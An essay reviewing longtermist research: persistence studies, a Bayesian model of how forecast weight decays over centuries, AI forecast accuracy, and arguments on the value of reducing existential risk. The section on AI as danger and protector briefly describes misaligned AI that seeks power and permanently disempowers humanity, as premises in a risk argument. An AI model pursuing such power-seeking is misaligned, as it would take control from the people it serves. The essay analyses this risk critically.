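In 2021, Jaime Sevilla reviewed seven persistence papers, which helped William MacAskill decide whether to rely on such results in a book. Bernard gave feedback, but the conclusions are Sevilla's. Sevilla found "moderate evidence" for long-term causal effects that pass from parents to children.

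Sevilla looked for three kinds of support. The first was a correlation between past and present that holds under different choices of control variables. The second was a natural experiment, such as the distance from the coast. The third was evidence from the children of immigrants. If people grew up in the same country but their parents came from different ones, their current surroundings cannot easily explain the differences between them, so something they got from their parents is a more likely cause.

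A rough average of the correlations suggested that a one standard deviation difference in the historical event goes with a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. For the studies that tried to identify a causal effect, the figure was 0.11. These effects are modest. In a regression with no other variables, a coefficient of 0.11 means that the historical event accounts for about 1% of the variance in the outcome. A historical event may therefore have lasting effects but be of little use for predicting what a particular place or person will be like.

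Even these averages may be too high. Morgan Kelly argued in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) that many persistence studies greatly overstate their statistical certainty, because places near each other tend to be alike. In a survey of 1,000 villages in ten regions, for example, villages in the same region might have almost the same history and level of trust. A standard calculation would treat them as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, when there are really closer to ten. With so few, a historical variable and a modern one can easily be correlated by chance.

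Kelly tested this by replacing the historical variables in published studies with random numbers, generated so that nearby places had similar values. In many of the studies, the random numbers predicted the modern outcome about as well as the real variable had. A natural experiment does not necessarily avoid the problem, because a variable like distance from the coast also changes gradually across a map and can correlate by chance with anything else that does.

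The slave trade study shows how hard it can be to settle such a dispute. Sevilla doubted the study mainly because of Kelly's critique, part of which involved excluding respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria as outliers. A reader, Faatima Osman, asked whether this was fair, given that Nigeria has the largest population in Africa. Respondents from the three countries made up about a quarter of the sample. Sevilla decided that they could not reasonably count as outliers, and came to trust the study more.

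Persistence studies also have a selection problem that better statistics would not fix. Historians and economists study events that they suspect had lasting effects, and a finding that a medieval tax had no lasting effect is unlikely to get much attention. So even if every published study were correct, together they would show that some effects last for centuries, but not how common this is. Sevilla also left open whether effects usually fade, stay the same or grow over time. Many persistence studies compare one moment in the past with one in the present, so they don't show what happened in between.

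#### Lasting and foreseeable effects

Someone who wants to improve the far future needs effects that are foreseeable as well as lasting, and an effect can last without being foreseeable. In a persistence study, the researcher starts with a modern outcome and looks back for a cause. A researcher who already knows that levels of trust differ between ethnic groups can pick the slave trade, out of everything that happened, as a possible explanation. A person in 1750 who wanted to know the trade's effects in 2005 would have had to think of trust, judge whether it would rise or fall, and guess whether two centuries of colonial rule, independence and migration would wipe out the change.

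Researchers could in principle also use historical data to test foreseeability. They could measure an event's effects after 50 years and use only those to predict its effects after 150, much as the surrogate index does over shorter periods. Bernard left roughly this extension to economic history for a separate paper. The main difficulty is measuring the intermediate effects. To test the slave trade result this way, a researcher would need to know how much people trusted their neighbours in about 1900, when there were no surveys of trust.

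## What growing uncertainty implies for existential-risk and AI priorities

A donor needs more than Bernard's estimate that forecast noise grows by about 0.0009 a year to judge how seriously to take a prediction about the year 2500. In the Rethink Priorities report on uncertainty over time, he put the estimate into a model by Duncan Webb, which combines a prediction with what the donor believed before seeing it.

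### Weighing a signal against a prior

The idea comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who argued that donors should not take calculations of a charity's impact literally. A two-minute calculation and a careful RCT may both show that a programme is very good, but the RCT should change a donor's mind more because it is less noisy. In Bayesian terms, the calculation is a signal, the donor's earlier belief is the prior, and combining them gives the posterior.

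In Webb's model, the donor receives one signal for each future year. The signal for year t is the true benefit in that year plus an error, which is zero on average but has a variance that grows with t. The prior has a mean of zero, so before seeing any evidence the donor thinks harm and benefit are equally likely. If the prior and the errors both follow a bell curve, the donor's best estimate of the benefit in year t is the signal multiplied by

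w(t) = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance at t)

Bernard set the prior variance at 0.054, the variance of the true effects across his trials. The noise grows by about 0.00087 a year before rounding, so it reaches 0.054 after about 62 years. At that point the signal gets half the weight, and a prediction of 100 units of benefit becomes an estimate of 50. The weight falls to 10% after 561 years and to 1% after 6,168.

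| How the noise grows | Years until 10% weight | Years until 1% weight |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate, same question | 561 | 6,168 |
| Upper bound, same question | 158 | 1,735 |
| Central estimate, all questions | 187 | 2,047 |
| Upper bound, all questions | 84 | 923 |
| Faster and faster | 68 | 337 |
| More and more slowly | 13,276 | 484,318 |

Bernard chose the curves in the last two rows himself, rather than deriving them from data, to see how much the shape matters, because 20 years of results are too few to reveal the true shape. He called it a "heroic assumption" that noise would keep growing linearly, and even the 10% point in the first row is 28 times further away than his longest trial.

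Even the wide range from 68 to 13,276 years leaves out the possibility that the noise does not grow. Bernard dropped the lower ends of his intervals because they are negative, and a squared error cannot be negative. If the true growth were zero, the signal's weight would never fall.

The calculation also gives too much weight to short-range predictions, because it sets the initial noise at zero. In the eight trials, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.133, or a variance of about 0.018. If the noise started at that level, the weight would start at 75% instead of 100%, though it would fall to 10% only about 20 years sooner.

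#### Adding up the years

A weight of 10% in year 561 may sound as if almost all the value comes before then. It doesn't, because there are so many years afterwards. If a programme is predicted to bring the same benefit every year for T years, the weights add up to about

62 × ln(1 + T/62)

years' worth of benefit at full weight. That is about 60 years' worth after a century, 177 after a thousand years and 600 after a million. Each time the period becomes ten times longer, the total eventually rises by about another 143. So the model shrinks the value of the far future enormously, from a million years' worth to 600, but puts no ceiling on it. The first 561 years hold less than a quarter of the million-year total.

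How the noise grows over time matters even more here than in the table. If its growth keeps speeding up, as in the fifth row, the total can never exceed about 38 years' worth, but if its growth keeps slowing down, as in the last row, a million years count for about 16,500 years' worth.

These totals assume that the benefit stays constant over time. Under the central estimate, the weight eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. A predicted benefit that grows in proportion to t would cancel this decline, so year 100,000 would count about as much as year 10,000. Someone who expects humanity to spread through space and multiply could accept Bernard's central estimate and still conclude that the far future matters most.

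### Objections to the model

For simplicity, Bernard kept the prior variance at 0.054 for every year. He suspected that it should grow over time, since people who know nothing about an action are probably less sure of its effects in the distant future than next year. Vasco Grilo, a reader, argued in a comment that it should shrink, because an action can make a much bigger difference in ten years than in ten million.

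The assumption about prior variance has a large effect. In year 100 the weight is 38% if the prior variance stays constant, 24% if it has halved and 55% if it has doubled. If the prior variance grew in proportion to the noise, the weight would never change. Bernard replied that more work on priors would be valuable, but he was unsure whether this was a "crucial consideration", as Grilo had called it. How the prior variance changes seems at least as important as how the noise grows, which the exercise set out to measure. The trials could offer a little evidence by showing whether true effects spread out or bunch together over 20 years.

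The mean of the prior matters too. Bernard thinks zero is reasonable for an action picked at random, but a donor choosing from a list others have already filtered should start higher. If the signal is 1 and has the same variance as the prior, raising the prior mean from zero to 0.5 raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.75.

Grilo used Bernard's figures again in a 2025 discussion with Jim Buhler and took them to mean that 90% of an action's effects occur within 68 to about 13,300 years. This misreads the figures, which are how long it takes for the weight on a single year's signal to fall to 10%. That weight measures how much to trust a prediction, not how much of the effect is left.

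Buhler objected that some effects clearly last, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for tens of thousands of years. Grilo answered that the question is whether emitting an extra kilogram today means there will be an extra kilogram in the atmosphere in a thousand years. Buhler then asked about the first people to spread Christianity. Grilo guessed that they had only brought forward, by a few decades to a century, changes that would have happened anyway, and that most of their impact therefore came before the year 200. Bernard's trials cannot test that guess because they followed people for 20 years at most.

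The use of bell curves is another simplification. Bernard notes that somebody who expects AI to go either very well or very badly has a prior with two peaks, and the average of the two may be an outcome that person considers unlikely. Grilo suggested a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the benefit follows a bell curve, and Bernard accepted that his results would then apply to the logarithm. The model would then discount huge predictions much more heavily. If the prior's median is 1, a signal of a million with 10% weight gives a median estimate of about 4 instead of 100,000. But a lognormal benefit is always positive, so this version cannot represent an action that might do harm.

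### Forecasts about AI

Bernard thought the model could also be useful for the inputs to AI risk, such as computing power, spending and scores on capability tests. An analyst can extrapolate these from existing data, much as the surrogate index does. The results are state forecasts, so they don't show what any action would achieve, but somebody choosing between actions still needs to know how soon powerful AI is likely to arrive.

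Recent experience suggests that the model would do badly here. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with the outcomes and found that most were too low. Todd had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

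Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd may have been too optimistic about AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, although experienced forecasters had been the best calibrated group in Bernard's study.

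Webb's model assumes that forecast errors average zero. If forecasts of AI progress are usually too low, the model makes them worse. Someone whose prior is that scores won't change would give the 32% forecast less than full weight, so their estimate would be lower and further from 94%.

Correcting the bias first, as Bernard did with the surrogate index, would be harder for AI forecasts. He had the right answers from the trials, but nobody has them for AI in 2040. An analyst could estimate a correction from past forecasts that were too low, but many of them missed for the same reason. Progress sped up in 2024 and, as Todd explains, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. Dozens of low forecasts may therefore amount to one mistake, and correcting for it would make new forecasts too high if progress slowed down.

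Bernard's estimate of how fast noise grows does not apply to AI forecasts either. Under his central estimate, a forecast made 16 months ahead keeps about 98% of its weight. Todd's FrontierMath forecast, which covered about 16 months, was 62 percentage points too low before that period ended. Bernard had warned that data from other fields might give quite different results.

### Preventing extinction

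The best-known longtermist actions do not fit the model very neatly. They aim to get humanity through a dangerous period, after which the benefit continues by itself. Christian Tarsney built his model in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* for this kind of action. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, it compares $1 million spent on public health in poorer countries with $1 million spent on research to prevent pandemics. The benefit of preventing extinction lasts until some later event cancels it, such as another catastrophe that kills everyone.

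If such an event has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the benefit has a 57% chance of lasting to year 561 and a 0.2% chance of lasting to year 6,168, compared with Bernard's weights of 10% and 1% for those years. Tarsney's approach therefore gives more weight to the next few centuries and less to the very distant future. It also limits the total benefit, to 1,000 years' worth if the yearly benefit is constant. But if humanity settles space and the benefit grows with the cube of time, Tarsney finds that the pandemic research does more good as long as the yearly chance is below about 0.0135%.

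Bernard acknowledged the problem but replied that the numbers in a model like Tarsney's are much harder to estimate from data. He also argued that his own model can handle extinction, because an analyst can treat the difference between a world with the action and a world without it as a stream of yearly benefits. That works for adding up the benefits, but if an analyst is wrong about whether an action prevents extinction, the estimate is wrong for every later year at once. We can learn little about that kind of mistake from the slow growth of errors in trials of cash transfers.

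#### Why high risk can make prevention less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad used a simpler version of the same idea in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose every century of human existence has the same value, and humanity has a 20% chance of going extinct in each one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect five centuries' worth of value, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. The cut is worth 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century's value.

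If the risk is 2% per century, surviving this one is worth 50 centuries, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, so the cut is again worth a tenth of a century. A high risk makes prevention look urgent, but it also shortens the future it would save, and under constant risk the two effects cancel exactly. If the risk is 20%, even cutting it by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five ninths of a century.

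Reducing existential risk is worth far more if the danger is temporary. The "time of perils" hypothesis says that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century afterwards. Surviving this century then gives humanity an expected future of about 10,000 centuries, so the same cut in risk is worth about 200 centuries, or 2,000 times as much as before.

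This depends on the danger passing quickly. By Thorstad's calculations, the cut is worth 160 centuries if the 20% risk lasts for two centuries, 27 if it lasts for ten, and a tenth of a century if it lasts for 50. Over 50 centuries, humanity is so unlikely to survive until the danger passes that making the first century slightly safer hardly matters.

Thorstad considered three reasons to expect humanity to become safe soon and found none strong enough. Humanity may become wiser, or richer societies may spend more on safety, but neither seems likely to reduce the risk by the huge factor required. Settling other planets would mostly protect against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risk. Thorstad left out a fourth reason, that AI might protect humanity,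 because it raised too many questions for one paper.

### AI as danger and protector

Bernard (2023) examines that fourth reason in *Charting the precipice*. He chose the AI version of the time of perils because it seemed the most convincing to people who study existential risk. In this version, the main danger is misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Ord puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 10%. But if humanity builds aligned AI first, that AI removes the other dangers and keeps them away.

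Bernard broke the argument into four claims and 18 premises. He took the first five premises from a report by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI.

| Claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now | AI that can plan and act strategically becomes feasible; people have strong incentives to deploy it; aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI; some misaligned AI seeks power; some of it permanently disempowers humanity; other risks are real but do not wipe us out first |
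| Aligned AI makes the risk very low | It can solve the other risks; it stops misaligned AI; it stays aligned indefinitely; bad actors never control it; there are no unknown risks |
| The future is big and good | Aligned AI produces a lot of value; human lives are good; animal lives are not too bad; digital minds matter and their lives are not too bad; we do not meet aliens |
| Morality gives this future great weight | Value adds up across lives; future lives do not count for much less |

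The second claim requires AI to be a very effective protector. In the example above, the risk falls from 20% to 0.01% per century. Since 0.01% is also Ord's estimate for natural risks alone, AI would have to nearly eliminate all other risks. Reducing the total to 1% would still be a remarkable achievement, but cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 2 centuries instead of 200.

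Bernard also mentions that developers may have to make AI less capable to keep it aligned, which could leave it too weak to deal with the other dangers. Some solutions may be politically unacceptable, for example if preventing engineered pandemics required constant surveillance of everyone who could make one.

A reader who complained that 18 premises were a lot asked Bernard which ones he found least plausible. He replied that "no unknown unknowns" seemed the least plausible, though it is hard to assess by its nature. He was also least sure of the second claim, especially whether AI could drastically reduce the other risks, stop misaligned AI and remain aligned almost forever. The rapid progress that Todd describes makes very capable AI more likely, but does not show that it would stay aligned.

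#### How small a probability is enough

Bernard thinks it is reasonable to give this version of the time of perils a low probability. To illustrate, if all 18 premises are necessary and independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.00038%. It rises to 0.56% if each premise has a 75% chance, and to 15% if each has a 90% chance.

Bernard warns against taking these numbers seriously. Some premises may be unnecessary, and many are correlated. An AI that could solve every other existential risk could probably stop a misaligned AI too, so multiplying the premises' probabilities as if they were independent makes the conclusion look less likely than it is.

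Even a low probability may be enough, however. Under a constant 20% risk, the cut is worth a tenth of a century. A time of perils in which it is worth 200 centuries adds as much expected value at a probability of 0.05%. At 0.56%, it adds about 11 times as much. At 0.00038%, it adds less than a hundredth as much and hardly affects the decision. The effect therefore ranges from negligible to decisive across the probabilities in Bernard's illustration, and he didn't defend any particular one.

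*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to Thorstad, similarly argues that very long futures dominate the calculation unless a person is almost certain that humanity will never bring the risk close to zero. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, adds that a constant risk might be far below 0.1% a year, which would make the expected future much longer even without a time of perils.

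Bernard does not deny that small probabilities can dominate an expected value, but he argues that anyone who relies on this argument alone has to be comfortable letting probabilities below 1% decide what they do. He was assessing only one argument for reducing existential risk, and noted that such work may be about as cost-effective as global health or farmed animal programmes even counting only the next few generations.

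#### Other objections

One reader pointed out that the argument does not depend on any risk besides AI. If misaligned AI is a serious threat, the other risks only have to be small enough that humanity survives until it builds aligned AI. Bernard agreed and said he had included the other risks because people who hold this view usually worry about them too.

Another reader challenged the moral premises. Bernard had presented the idea that value adds up across lives as part of what makes the future overwhelmingly important, and listed theories that reject it. The reader replied that some of those theories can also give enormous weight to preventing extinction. Even someone who cares only about people alive today might do so, if medical advances could let those people live extremely long lives. But the same reasoning could favour building AI sooner, because people who die before the advances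 arrive would miss out on them.

Our extinction would be a much smaller loss if aliens with values like ours would later settle the same part of space. Bernard accepted this, but said he was uncomfortable with his priorities depending on something "as abstract and unknowable as the existence of aliens".
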